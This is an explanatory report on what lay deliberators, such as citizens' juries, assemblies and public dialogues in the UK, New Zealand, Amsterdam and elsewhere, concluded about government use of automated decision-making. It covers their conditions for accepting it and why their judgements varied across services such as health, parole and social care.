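# What lay deliberators conclude about automated decisions by government

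## What have members of the public been asked to judge, and how?

In automated decision-making (ADM), a computer system carries out some or all of the steps in a decision. Governments use it in deciding who gets parole, a visa or a welfare benefit, and who moves up a hospital waiting list. Since about 2018, universities, charities and public bodies in several countries have gathered groups of people without special expertise, explained to them how such systems work, and asked for their judgement. These people, called lay deliberators, discuss the information together and reach conclusions. Unlike most opinion polls, a deliberation records what people think after they have spent some hours or days looking into a matter.

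### Assisting an official and replacing one

In most government automated decision-making (ADM), an algorithm (a set of instructions that a computer follows) produces a score or a recommendation, and an official then decides. This is called decision support. *Towards trustworthy and trusted automated decision-making in Aotearoa* (2020), a report to the New Zealand government from its technology advisers, the Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand, applies the term ADM to any decision process in which algorithms do part of the work.

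Two systems in the same report support human decisions. New Zealand's Department of Corrections uses a tool called ROC*ROI (risk of reconviction and risk of imprisonment) to give a person a risk score. The score informs several decisions about that person, including whether to grant parole, but people still make the decisions. Immigration New Zealand runs a risk algorithm on visa applications, which helps its staff decide and speeds up their work. An example from outside the report shows an algorithm replacing human judgement. In 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled school exams in the United Kingdom, an algorithm determined students' final results, and no official weighed up each student's case.

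The law often depends on this difference. British rules concern wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so a parole score that an official takes into account would normally fall outside them. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that on 5 February 2026 a more permissive regime built on safeguards replaced a general prohibition with narrow exceptions. Nearly all the British deliberations took place before this change.

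### How the groups work

Organisers have mostly used three formats. The citizens' jury is the most like a court, with roughly 12 to 30 people hearing witnesses over several days and answering a set question. According to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, Ned Crosby of the Jefferson Center in the United States and Peter Dienel of the University of Wuppertal in Germany introduced the method in the 1970s. Organisers typically invite people at random, then choose from those who accept so that the jury reflects the population recorded in the census. The jurors read background material, question witnesses (some neutral, some arguing for a side) and deliberate, in small groups or all together. They decide by consensus or by a vote, and many juries require a supermajority of about 70 percent. Jurors often write the report themselves, and dissenters sometimes add their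 own.

Juries on ADM have followed this model loosely, especially in recruitment. The organisers of two juries in Manchester and Coventry in 2019 advertised mainly on a job website. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that 451 people applied and the organisers picked 36, matching them to the census on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match the public's prior views on automation, and paid each juror £500 for the five days. A panel of three outsiders checked the materials for bias. The RSA, a British charity, used a market research company to recruit its 2018 jury, and sought roughly equal numbers of people who felt positive, negative and neutral about technology. The RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* (2019) also describes two extra workshops with young men from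 ethnic minorities, held because a minority's experiences are easily overlooked in a jury that mirrors the whole population.

Health juries have varied just as much. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care* describes a 2023 jury for which the Sortition Foundation sent out invitations at random. In Ireland, the patient-led body IPPOSI ran a jury in 2024, and the broadcaster RTÉ announced that any adult living in the country could apply. That jury had 24 members and worked for 12 weeks (Saintraint, 2025, *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare*).

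Assemblies and conventions are similar to juries but larger. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) says a citizens' assembly usually has about 30 to 200 people. The US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, which Brookings (2023) calls the country's first national deliberative event on AI, had 40. They met by video. They came from 21 states and heard from eight computer scientists and ethicists, according to Zhang's *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (2024). Government was one of several topics, as the systems they considered drew on search histories, health records, images of faces and administrative data. The French city of Montpellier also held a convention of 40 people. Its organisers excluded anyone with a professional tie to AI and deliberately included people who seldom use digital technology, according to the OIDP's *2025 Award "Best Practice in Citizen Participation"*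 (2025). The members questioned experts and then drafted an opinion for the elected councillors, published as the Convention citoyenne de Montpellier's *Quelle intelligence artificielle au service des habitants et du territoire* (2024).

A public dialogue is a series of facilitated workshops that ends in a researcher's report of themes, with no formal verdict. The research company BritainThinks ran one in 2021 for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body. It covered transparency, meaning public information that a system is in use, what it is for, what data it uses and who is responsible for it. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), the company's report, describes 36 recruits chosen to vary in their trust in institutions and skill with technology. Twelve had recent experience of one of the settings under discussion: automated parking enforcement,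 video job interviews, or the police and courts. Each person did tasks on an online platform and joined 90-minute video discussions in groups of six. In the last phase, they worked with the moderators to design sample notices telling the public about an algorithm.

The most recent dialogue, reported in *AI in Local Government* (2026) by ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, took place in and around Cambridge. It began with 95 residents online, 29 of whom then met in person. Six months later, a group of 26 came back to question the researchers behind six live council projects, such as one that predicts which social housing will need repairs. Few of the other groups could question the people building the systems they were judging.

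New Zealand's workshops also fit this format, but the Digital Council selected participants differently. It wanted people whom ADM affects most and whom its designers seldom hear, so it recruited through community organisations. Blind people, young people who had been in state care, women with migrant and refugee backgrounds, and members of the general public each had their own sessions. Participants worked through six fictional stories based on real systems, including the parole score and the visa algorithm. For each story, they rated their trust and the benefit they saw on a "comfort board", a large printed grid they could walk on, and then discussed what would make them more comfortable.

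Amsterdam went further in that direction by consulting an existing body close to a service users' council, which is a standing or convened group of people who are themselves subject to the decisions in question. The city's Participation Council (*Participatieraad*) had up to 15 members, a mix of citizens and representatives of interest groups, who advised on work and welfare whether or not the city had asked. In late 2021, a team of officials presented the council with Slimme Check ("smart check"), an algorithm meant to help staff choose which benefit applications to investigate. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the team explained the data, the variables and its own tests for bias, and took questions. The council then deliberated and issued formal advice in March 2022. Its members had not been sampled to mirror the population, and the city discontinued the council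 as of 2024.

### Votes, recommendations and themes

These procedures leave behind different kinds of evidence, and it is easy to read them all as "what the public thinks".

In Manchester and Coventry, 36 jurors voted anonymously and could each give up to three reasons, so the results show how many jurors chose each option. But they could choose only among options that someone else had written, in this case three imaginary systems for each of four scenarios. With 36 voters, one juror changing their mind would also move the result by almost three percentage points.

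An agreed recommendation is a statement that a group was willing to endorse. It can contain conditions that no organiser had thought of, and in Montpellier the members also chose the wording. But a recommendation that barely passed, with 71 percent support, looks the same as a unanimous one unless the jury publishes its votes or a minority report. The Amsterdam advice, by contrast, is the position of a body that speaks for people on benefits. It does not show what share of the city's residents would have agreed, though most residents would never have had Slimme Check run on them.

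A researcher's list of themes is usually the best source for people's reasons but the least reliable for how many people gave each one. "Many participants" could mean twelve people or twenty-five, and the researcher decided which remarks belonged together. Van der Veer and colleagues analysed the jurors' reasons as well as counting their votes. To limit the influence of any one researcher's judgement, they had a second researcher independently code a tenth of the material, and they kept the people who ran the juries out of the analysis. BritainThinks warns that the figures from its dialogue are not statistically significant.

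Some projects mix the types. The RSA wrote its jury's report itself, which makes the project look like a dialogue, but it asked the jurors to agree a summary of each session at the next one. The British innovation charity Nesta used deliberative polling, in which people answer survey questions as they learn and discuss. Its two pilots tested tools that assist staff: Consult, which sorts responses to government consultations, and Magic Notes, which cuts paperwork for social workers. Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025) therefore gives percentages for the 144 people who assessed Consult alongside the arguments they made. Nesta's workshops were short. Those on Magic Notes lasted about three and a half hours each, by its own account, compared with five days in Manchester.

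The main cases, in order of date:

| Year | Case and place | People | Length | Recruitment | Question put | Type of output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | RSA citizens' jury, England and Wales | 25–29 | 4 days over 5 months | Market research company | Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems? | Organiser's report, from summaries the jurors agreed | RSA |
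| 2019 | Manchester and Coventry citizens' juries, UK | 36 (two juries of 18) | 5 days each | Mainly job-site adverts, then matching to the census | Should AI systems give an explanation, even if that makes decisions less accurate? | Anonymous votes, with reasons | van der Veer and colleagues |
| 2020 | Digital Council workshops, New Zealand | 186 | Series of workshops over 2 months | Through community organisations | How far do you trust the algorithm in each of six scenarios, and what would make you more comfortable? | Organisers' report of themes | Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand |
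| 2021 | Dialogue on algorithmic transparency, UK (online) | 36, of whom 32 finished | 3 phases over 4 weeks | Selected for a diverse mix | Which transparency measures would most raise public understanding and trust? | Researchers' report and sample notices | BritainThinks |
| 2021–22 | Participation Council, Amsterdam | Up to 15 | A briefing and discussion, then private deliberation | Existing members | Advice on the use of Slimme Check for benefit applications | Formal advice | openresearch.amsterdam |
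| 2023 | Citizens' jury on AI in health care, Australia | 30 | 18 days, 3 of them in person | Random invitation, then matching to the population | When, if ever, should health systems use AI to detect or diagnose disease? | Recommendations | *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care* |
| 2023 | Public Assembly on High Risk AI, US (online) | 40 | 8 days | Random selection | Risks, harms and responsibility across four kinds of AI system | Organisers' report | Zhang |
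| 2023–24 | Citizens' convention, Montpellier | 40 | November to February | Selected by age, social background and district | What kind of AI would serve residents and the area? | Opinion written by the members | Convention citoyenne de Montpellier |
| 2024 | IPPOSI citizens' jury, Ireland | 24 | 12 weeks, online and in person | Open application | What should guide national policy on AI in healthcare? | Verdict with recommendations | Saintraint |
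| 2025 | Social readiness pilots, UK | 281 | 36 workshops, one per group | Members of the public and social care users | Are the benefits and risks of two specific tools acceptable? | Poll results and an advisory label | Nesta |
| 2025–26 | Dialogue on AI in local government, Cambridgeshire | 95 online; 29, then 26, in person | Online tasks and 2 workshops over 6 months | Selected to reflect the UK population | What hopes, conditions and red lines apply to AI in local government? | Researchers' report and a framework the participants developed | ai@cam |

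### What they knew at the start

Most participants knew very little about the subject beforehand. In the 2021 transparency dialogue, BritainThinks found almost no awareness that public bodies used algorithms, except among a handful of people who remembered the previous year's exam results. One of them still associated the word "algorithm" with "thousands of stressed-out students". Many participants had never heard the term or were unsure what it meant. When the researchers gave them a definition and asked for examples from daily life, people mentioned Netflix recommendations and predictive text, but also supermarket self-checkouts, which don't make decisions about people.

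Many people asked about automated decisions did not know they were in use. In an April 2018 survey of 2,074 British adults commissioned by the RSA, 32 percent were aware that AI was used to make decisions in general, and only 9 percent were aware of automated decision systems in criminal justice. In New Zealand, some participants were startled to learn that systems like those in the scenarios existed. Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment*, a study for Britain's data protection regulator, found that job applicants tended to assume a decision was either human or automated. That assumption leaves out decision support, the form of automation that governments use most.

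People may also know little about the process that a computer is supposed to improve. Nesta's participants had hardly heard of public consultations, so before they could judge a tool for analysing the responses, someone had to explain how officials analyse them by hand. Much of what lay deliberators know about government ADM when they reach a view therefore comes from the scenarios the organisers wrote and the witnesses they invited.

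By 2026, the Cambridgeshire residents had plenty of experience of AI at home and at work, and many took "AI" to mean ChatGPT and its rivals. They tended to expect the same invented facts, heavy energy use and dependence on American companies from any system a council might adopt, including small models built locally for a single task. After the researchers pointed out the differences, participants changed their assessments of the projects.

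## Do they accept automated decisions by government, and on what conditions?

Lay deliberators mostly accept automated decisions by government, provided that the system helps an official instead of deciding alone and that certain safeguards are in place. British groups have given versions of this answer since 2018, and a Belgian panel gave a similar one in 2024. But people can attach conditions for different reasons. Some like the system and want it done properly, others would keep it switched off until someone fixes it, and others assume it is coming whatever they say. These reasons are easier to tell apart when people discuss a particular system, as the RSA's jurors did in 2018.

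### The 2018 jury

The jury was asked, "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?", and the question stayed on the wall throughout. The RSA counts a system that only informs a decision as an automated decision system, so the question covered decision support as well as full automation. Before hearing about machines, the jurors discussed how they made decisions themselves and agreed that no method is foolproof. They then listed advantages of automation, such as that a computer can't be bribed, and disadvantages, such as that it can't be reasoned with.

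Their concerns became more specific when experts presented three cases. The first, recruitment, was mainly about private employers, though public bodies hire people too. An employment lawyer described tools that shortlist applicants, including HireVue, which analyses voices and faces in video interviews. Some jurors liked that these tools never get tired. Others said they couldn't judge a tool without knowing how its developers had trained it, and they doubted the science behind the face analysis. They worried that a company with mostly white male staff would get software that prefers white men. Jurors were more open to software that helps decide on pay rises and promotions. One woman preferred it because she believed she was facing age discrimination from her employer. The lawyer pointed out that the same software could suggest whom to dismiss. For hiring, jurors wanted useful feedback for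 rejected applicants and an outside body to set rules for employers.

The jurors were most positive about automated systems in the National Health Service (NHS). A policy analyst showed them InnerEye, which marks out anatomy on CT scans so that specialists can find and track tumours faster, and iKnife, which helps surgeons identify cancerous tissue. They were impressed by both, but were more sceptical of automated triage on the NHS's 111 phone line. They also wanted to be sure that insurers could never use their data against them.

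Because the jurors had responded so favourably, the organisers gave them a harder example, a system that predicts whether a patient would benefit from a treatment. Some patients could lose out under this system, and the jurors asked for much more. They wanted a person to deliver the decision face to face, explain the policy behind it and any alternatives, and say how to challenge it. One juror would not accept a refusal that came from the system alone.

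The criminal justice case was about the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham's police force used to sort people under arrest into three groups by their risk of reoffending. HART is a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It uses 34 pieces of information, mostly about past offences but also including gender and postcode. People at moderate risk can join a four-month programme and avoid a conviction if they keep to its terms. A custody officer sees the score and makes the decision. Jurors feared that the postcode would bias the results, and some doubted that 62 percent accuracy was good enough. The witnesses assured them several times that the officer had the final say. The jurors' views remained mixed, with some support for a tool that informs the decision.

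Jurors were less open to police use of facial recognition, and most of their objections were about the police. They thought the force was institutionally racist and expected the technology to make this worse. They also asked why innocent people should have their faces scanned. The RSA heard similar views in its two workshops with young people from ethnic minorities. Several of the more than 20 participants said the police shouldn't use the technology unless it was perfect. One said that 70 percent accuracy is easy to accept "if you're never at risk of being stopped and searched". A couple of others thought a fully accurate system might be fairer than stop and search, because it would screen everyone.

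The jurors liked the use of AI in healthcare best. But the RSA's press release summarised each case in a sentence or two, and on healthcare it reported only that AI would lack the emotional depth to deal with patients.

### What the jurors required

The question practically asked for a list of conditions, though the words "if any" left room to refuse. The RSA grouped the jury's conditions by stage:

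- At the design stage, training data should be diverse and free of bias. Developers should collect no more data than the system needs, share it only in anonymous form and protect it from hackers. The system should make predictions and leave the decision to a trained person.
- At the creation stage, law and policy should say who is responsible for testing, monitoring and audits. Independent outsiders should carry out the audits, under standards from a body for that sector. There should be a back-up for when the system fails, and protection for people it might harm because of their race, religion or postcode.
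- At the application stage, organisations should tell the public when and how they use a system. The law should ban discrimination and require an explanation of particular decisions, and people should be able to appeal. Staff should have training, including in ethics. Safeguards should be stronger where a mistake could do more harm, and there should be policies to protect people from unemployment.

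The RSA also produced a one-page version for institutions, with seven conditions. In many of the cases the jurors were adamant that a person must decide, but this version leaves that rule out, so an organisation could meet all seven conditions with a fully automated system.

### From risk scores to note-takers

HART puts people into categories. By 2025, some groups were judging language models, which write or sort text for officials. Magic Notes records a social worker's meeting, transcribes it and drafts a summary, which the social worker corrects before filing. Consult picks out themes in consultation responses, and officials choose which ones to use. Participants liked the fact that neither tool makes decisions. Still, they were much keener on one than the other, according to Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* and Nesta's *How does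 the public feel about social workers using AI?*

| Answer after deliberating | Consult (144 people) | Magic Notes (101 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about its use in public services | 60% | 83% |
| Comfortable with the level of risk | 42% | 72% |
| Benefits outweigh the risks | 45% | 74% |
| Human oversight among the most important safeguards | 85% | 89% |

A further 36 people who receive social care assessed Magic Notes, and 75 percent were positive. This share was not statistically significantly different from the general public's, but they complained more about mistakes in the notes that social workers already write by hand, and they wanted to test the tool and review its summaries themselves.

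In the last row of the table, 89 percent is the share of participants who chose human oversight when asked which safety measures for Magic Notes mattered most to them. They could choose up to three. Nesta says these participants thought oversight was a necessary safeguard, but the result doesn't show how many would reject the tool without it. Someone who chose three other measures may also have thought oversight essential. One participant in the Consult sessions said of the limit of three that nobody should take the remaining measures to be unimportant.

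### What has changed since 2018

Several other groups have discussed AI more broadly. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* describes 12 members of the public who attended events around the UK government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and made recommendations on the governance of AI in general to government, industry, civil society and universities. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) contains a text that 60 Belgians, chosen by lot, drafted and approved over three weekends. Their subjects ranged from deepfakes to tax.

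Two British projects dealt more directly with public services. *AI and the Missions for Government* (Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer, 2024) reports on day-long workshops with 40 people in Liverpool and Cambridge about health, policing, education and energy. *Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation* (Civic Data Cooperative, 2025) describes how 59 residents of the Liverpool area, recruited through a random mail-out, spent four days in March 2025 suggesting and ranking principles for the use of data and AI. Residents and stakeholders then reviewed the principles further and produced a charter of 11.

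The most lasting conclusion is that AI should assist people, not replace them. The Belgian panel called human involvement and human contact the two foundations for developing AI. The word "co-pilot" came up repeatedly in the 2024 workshops. In Cambridgeshire, participants did not want AI to make decisions that directly affect how people live. Support for independent oversight has also lasted, and participants in Harris and colleagues' group interviews wanted members of the public on the oversight bodies. Concerns about bias, security and jobs have persisted too. Participants raised job losses even though the RSA's facilitators steered jurors back to the set question and the 2024 workshops focused on staff workloads. By 2026 the Cambridgeshire participants were asking who would give young people their first job if software did the entry-level work.

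Two of the jury's conditions have become looser. The RSA's jurors wanted organisations to share only anonymous data. Newer groups were often frustrated with services that don't share data with each other, and some hoped AI would help connect them. The University of Liverpool's page on the *Liverpool City Region Community Data and AI Charter* even gives better data sharing between organisations as a way to improve services. But Cambridgeshire participants were uneasy about a housing project that would combine records about vulnerable tenants, even though the data would be anonymous.

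The other condition is a legal right to an explanation of a particular decision. Newer groups more often asked for public information about where and why a public body uses AI, and for records that let someone trace an output back to its source. This may reflect the tools they discussed. A person can ask why they got a high risk score, but a meeting summary is either right or wrong, so they need a way to correct it.

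The new groups have also added conditions, the most basic being that AI should meet a real need. In the first phase of ai@cam's dialogue, Cambridgeshire residents put noticeable improvements in people's lives ahead of cost savings. In the second phase, some said councils should ask whether they needed AI at all for work that people already do well. Participants in several groups wanted any time or money saved to go back into the service. When the Magic Notes groups heard that the tool would free up social workers' time, one participant thought a manager would just hand out five extra cases.

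Other groups added a right to refuse. Participants in the 2024 workshops asked for services that people could use without AI, and the Magic Notes groups wanted social workers to get permission each time they recorded a meeting. The Magic Notes groups doubted that some children and very vulnerable older people could give permission, and some participants thought the tool unsuitable for cases of abuse. The Cambridgeshire participants wanted a named person responsible for every system, an exit plan in case it failed, and honest reports of failures as well as successes. They also wanted a charter that would outlast changes in political leadership. Energy and water use, which are absent from the RSA jury's list, were a major concern in Cambridgeshire and one of the two biggest worries about Consult.

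### Three meanings of "yes, if"

Suppose a council has a tool ready but one safeguard is missing. If participants said yes with safeguards, the council should add the missing one and carry on. If they said no until the safeguards exist, it should keep the tool switched off until then. If they were only resigned to the tool, they never approved it, and their conditions were an attempt to limit the damage. The reports don't sort their findings this way, so some inference is needed.

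The clearest examples of acceptance with safeguards are the NHS tools that find tumours and, for most of the people asked, Magic Notes. Participants also accepted two of the Cambridgeshire projects with safeguards. One digitises the maps that people send in with planning applications, and the other analyses housebuilders' answers to an annual survey. A participant called the map tool "a data project and not a human project". The Liverpool charter also reads as a yes, but residents were asked to say what good uses of data look like, so they had little opportunity to refuse. The Civic Data Cooperative presents the result as a social licence for innovation.

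The workshop participants who wanted facial recognition to be perfect first were rejecting it until safeguards exist, and perhaps rejecting it altogether. Some of the RSA's jurors likewise would allow fully automated decisions only if the system was always right. Although 60 percent of participants felt positive about Consult, 34 percent were not comfortable with the risk. More than three-quarters were still worried that someone could manipulate the tool by feeding it misleading responses, even after hearing how the developers planned to prevent this. One said they would feel differently once the developers had fixed the checks. So the 60 percent who felt positive did not necessarily support using Consult as it stood.

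Several participants raised a different problem with the Cambridgeshire project that predicts housing repairs. They said their council already knew about faults in its homes and hadn't repaired them. One said, "We're capable of raising problems ourselves". They wanted to know how the council would cope with a list of future repairs on top of its backlog. Their condition was that the council have the money and staff to act, which better software would not provide.

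Resignation is the hardest to spot, because a resigned person may ask for the same safeguards as an enthusiast. The timing of a deliberation can offer a clue. More than 100 councils were already piloting Magic Notes when Nesta asked the public about it, and several groups said that the discussion should have come first. The 83 percent who were positive about the tool may still have been sincere. They had good reason to like it, having heard that 93 percent of social workers in the pilots wanted to keep it, but their answer could no longer affect whether councils tried it. In 2018, the RSA's jurors asked whether they could opt out of automated decisions, and an expert told them that this might not be possible in any meaningful way. One member of the Belgian panel included the line "a world without AI is gone" in a poem for its report.

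ai@cam's *The next phase of the AI conversation* (2026) reports that people have stopped asking whether local government should use AI and now ask where it is the right tool. That could be a sign of growing acceptance. However, ai@cam had chosen and funded the six projects before the participants discussed them, so the format favoured questions about how to improve them. Some people questioned the need for AI anyway. The finding is better evidence of what people ask once a project exists than of whether they would have approved it.

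### Could anyone check that the conditions had been met?

A condition protects people only if someone outside the organisation can find out whether it has been met. The conditions vary a lot in this respect:

| Condition | Where it appears | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| A person makes the decision | RSA, Harris and colleagues, ai@cam | The rule is easy to check. Whether officials think for themselves is not, though spot checks and records of how often they overrule the system would help. |
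| Training data is free of bias | RSA | Impossible as worded. An auditor could compare error rates between groups if someone set an acceptable limit. |
| No unnecessary data | RSA | Compare the data the system uses with its stated purpose. |
| Independent audit | RSA | Easy, if the auditor publishes the report. |
| Public information about use | RSA, Harris and colleagues, ai@cam | Easy for systems the body has disclosed, hard for any it has left out. |
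| Named person and a way to appeal | ai@cam | Easy to see that they exist. The number of successful appeals would show more. |
| A real public need | ai@cam | Only if the body sets a target before it starts. |
| Savings go back into the service | Nesta, ai@cam | Difficult, since saved time doesn't appear in a budget. Caseloads and waiting times give some indication. |
| Low environmental cost | Nesta, ai@cam | Needs figures from the supplier, and a limit. |
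| Exit plan | ai@cam | Read the plan, or ask the body to rehearse it. |

People tended to set conditions that were easier to check when they were considering a real project. For the housing repairs tool, the Cambridgeshire participants suggested comparing the number of repairs and tenants' satisfaction before and after its introduction. The team behind the map tool had data on how long the work already took, so anyone could test the claim that the tool would save time. By contrast, a public body can decide for itself whether it has complied with a principle such as fairness.

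The RSA's jurors also wanted the auditor named before any wide rollout, and one participant in the Consult sessions wanted mandatory rules with "real repercussions". People in those sessions were often surprised that the safeguards weren't already compulsory. Nesta says Consult would need a new assessment if it started making recommendations, and set a similar rule for Magic Notes if that tool began advising on who is eligible for care. These are sensible limits on what the public agreed to, but Nesta's label is only advisory.

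Even consent is difficult to verify. Beam, the company behind Magic Notes, says that when recording isn't appropriate, many social workers dictate their notes to the tool after the meeting. Someone who refused to be recorded might therefore wrongly assume that AI had not been used in their case. A council would have to note separately whether a person refused to be recorded and whether they refused the use of AI.

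Some conditions also conflict with each other. Magic Notes links each part of a summary to the original recording, so a social worker can check it easily. Participants heard that the recording is deleted after 30 days. Some liked this because it protects privacy, while others wanted councils to keep recordings for longer in case they were needed as evidence. If a client disputes a summary after the recording is deleted, it can be checked only against the social worker's memory.

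## Why does the answer change from one public service to another?

The RSA's jurors were much more comfortable with automation in hospitals than in policing, and the juries in Manchester and Coventry also voted differently from one scenario to the next. The best evidence on why comes from the six scenarios that the Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand put to its workshops.

### The New Zealand workshops

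Toi Āria, a design research unit at Massey University, ran the workshops in September and October 2020, in Christchurch, Wellington, Palmerston North and online. West, Wilson and colleagues (2020) count 13 workshops, most for a single group, in *Māori Perspectives on Trust and Automated Decision-Making*, a report by Māori researchers for the Council. The groups included blind people, care-experienced young people, migrant and refugee women, Māori and Pacific youth, taxi drivers, and Whānau Ora navigators, who help Māori families with health and other services.

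The participants were not representative of the country. Women outnumbered men by 99 to 69, only 18 people lived in rural areas, and there was no session specifically for people in Auckland, the largest city. Some participants may also have volunteered. In *Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand #weeknotes (24)*, the Council's chair invited readers to enrol in a workshop on 12 October (Pham, 2020). People who volunteer to discuss algorithms probably know more about them than most, which makes it harder to compare the general public with the other groups.

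People stood on the Comfort Board, a grid with axes for trust and benefit that each run from 1 to 7. A diagonal scale runs from "very uncomfortable", where both are low, to "very comfortable", where both are high. Toi Āria's *The Comfort Board* explains that the grid uses "trust" where people might expect "risk". Someone who sees a great benefit but has no trust lands in the middle of the comfort scale, and so does someone who fully trusts a system they think is useless. A person's position therefore means little without the discussion that followed.

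Toi Āria also left gaps in the stories on purpose. According to Pham, the gaps were meant to make people uncomfortable, so that they would raise their concerns in their own words. Leaving gaps is a good way to find out what people want to know, but it also makes them more likely to ask for information.

| Scenario | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Media | A streaming service uses your viewing history to recommend shows | You give it more information to improve the recommendations |
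| Recruitment | A search engine sorts job adverts and collects your data | An algorithm filters your CV |
| Youth support | Your teenager leaves school and gets an offer of help because of a risk score | How accurate the score is, and how the help turned out |
| Immigration | A risk algorithm helps staff decide on visas faster | How the assessment works if someone appeals |
| Health | An algorithm sets priority on a surgical waiting list | An adjustment to make the list fairer to Māori and Pacific patients |
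| Criminal justice | A score estimates the risk of reconviction and imprisonment | Whether the score is statistically and socially fair |

The Council's report does not give people's positions on the board for each scenario, and neither does *Towards trusted and trustworthy automated decision making in Aotearoa* (Brown and Pendergrast, 2024), a presentation by two members of the project team. The six scenarios therefore can't be ranked. Pham does compare two of them, reporting that participants in a workshop with disabled people trusted the algorithm that decides who gets surgery less than the visa algorithm. One participant thought this was because surgery could affect them directly and visas wouldn't: "the closer it is to you, the more careful you are". Recent migrants might well have trusted the visa algorithm less.

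### The waiting list and the parole score

Five things affected how comfortable people were with automated decisions: how much was at stake, whether the task needed judgement, the institution's record, whether the help or penalty that followed did any good, and whether the data reflected past discrimination. In the comments that the researchers chose to publish, people had mixed views of the waiting list in the health scenario and were mostly hostile to the parole score in the criminal justice scenario.

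The health scenario was close to real policy. At the time, regional District Health Boards (DHBs) ran New Zealand's public hospitals. Capital & Coast DHB (2020) said that, among patients in the same clinical priority band, it considered ethnicity as well as urgency and waiting time. Auckland's board planned to set up Māori and Pacific advisory groups, hire "care navigators" to guide patients through the system, and test an "equity adjuster" on its waiting list, according to the NZ Herald. The Department of Corrections built the model behind the parole score, ROC*ROI, using the histories of more than 130,000 people with convictions. The score also informs the reports that judges receive before sentencing.

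People were generally less comfortable the more a decision could change someone's life, much as people in Britain based their trust on how likely and serious they thought the harm would be. But this can't explain why the comments on the surgery and parole scenarios differ, since a mistake in either could take years from someone's life. A likelier reason is that the surgery waiting list shares out something everyone on it wants, while the parole score can help keep a person in prison.

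Participants liked algorithms for tasks with a clear right answer, and one gave the example of buying petrol. In the recruitment scenario, another would trust software to match hard skills but not to judge softer ones. The waiting list has both kinds of task. Working out how long each patient has waited is simple arithmetic, and one Pacific youth leader would trust an algorithm with real-time data over a doctor, because doctors get tired and stressed. Someone else asked how the algorithm would choose between an 80-year-old and a 10-year-old with the same condition. People have to decide on a rule about age before a computer can apply it. Parole depends much more on judgement. Participants wanted to know whether the prisoner had changed, and a score based on past convictions is a poor guide to that.

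An institution's record also mattered. A blind or vision-impaired participant suspected that the people designing health algorithms had a different idea of "quality of life" from disabled people. In one version of the health story, an algorithm ranks people waiting for a kidney partly by how much they would benefit, so someone has to decide what counts as a benefit. On parole, one participant distrusted the whole justice system and said it couldn't be separated from the score. Toi Āria held workshops on child welfare with 83 people in the United States in 2018. Its *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* similarly reports that general distrust of the existing system contributed significantly to low comfort with algorithms.

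Even when an algorithm worked as designed, people tended to be uncomfortable if they thought the action that followed was ineffective. In the youth support scenario, a care-experienced participant said the issue was "what they're doing afterwards". Surgery has an obvious benefit, but changing the order of the waiting list doesn't help a patient whom no doctor has referred. Capital & Coast DHB attributed longer waits for Māori and Pacific people to problems with access and delays across the whole path to treatment, not to the scheduling of surgery. In parole decisions, the score estimates how likely someone is to be convicted again, but it doesn't show whether keeping them in prison longer would make that less likely.

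The last factor, past discrimination in the data, came up most sharply over parole. A member of the general public pointed out that the data show who was caught and convicted, which is not the same as who committed a crime. If the police and courts treat Māori more harshly, a Māori person will have a longer record than someone else who behaved the same way. The algorithm will then give them a higher score, which makes parole less likely.

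West and colleagues describe how this problem arose with ROC*ROI. The original model raised a person's risk score for being Māori. Tom Hemopo challenged this on behalf of Ngāti Kahungunu, a Māori tribe, at the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears claims that the government has breached its 1840 treaty with Māori. In 2004, Corrections set the weight on ethnicity to zero and recalibrated the other variables, which kept the tool as accurate as before. The tribunal thought this dealt with most of Hemopo's original concerns, but West and colleagues argue that if the accuracy is the same, the other variables must be standing in for ethnicity. In their view, the change has only hidden the problem and made it harder to audit.

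That argument is strong, because the tribunal itself said the change worked due to the high correlation between ethnicity and the other variables. Their other evidence is harder to interpret. Hemopo ran several tests with identical details except for ethnicity, and Māori still got higher scores. Stand-in variables can't explain this result, because they were identical too, yet West and colleagues find it unsurprising. If the tests were right, ethnicity was still directly affecting the score, which would be a different fault and contradict the official account.

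Health data have the same weakness. West and colleagues discuss nzRISK, a model that predicts a patient's risk of dying after surgery. Being Māori raises the predicted risk about as much as being nearly ten years older. West and colleagues warn that if hospitals used the model to fast-track low-risk patients, Māori could wait even longer. The equity adjustment in the health scenario also uses ethnicity, but to move Māori and Pacific patients up the waiting list. Removing ethnicity from every algorithm would therefore not make them all fair, because it would also remove this adjustment.

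### Why people judged the whole system

Participants rarely blamed the calculation. One participant in the workshop with disabled people called an algorithm "just a fancy calculator" and said they trusted it completely but did not trust the criteria people put into it. When participants talked about an "algorithm system", they included the organisation running it, the values behind it, how the data were collected and what happened to people afterwards. In this view, an accurate parole score could still be part of an unfair system if the convictions behind it were unfair or prison did the person no good.

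So the findings may not be about automation at all. Someone who distrusts the prison service would presumably also distrust a paper checklist filled in by its staff. An expert at a later meeting of Māori specialists similarly said that it is hard to trust automated decisions when the manual ones were never trustworthy.

Participants also distinguished between tasks within a single agency. In the immigration scenario, one wanted an algorithm to handle simple yes-or-no checks, with a human involved in anything more nuanced. Another thought it would be good to speed up an overloaded service. In New Public's *Can New Zealanders trust an automated government?*, two people who drafted the Council's report recall that most participants did not oppose every use of automated decision-making, even by a government they had little reason to trust. Participants also recognised that human decisions are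 imperfect, and some wanted a comparison of how well algorithms and people do the job.

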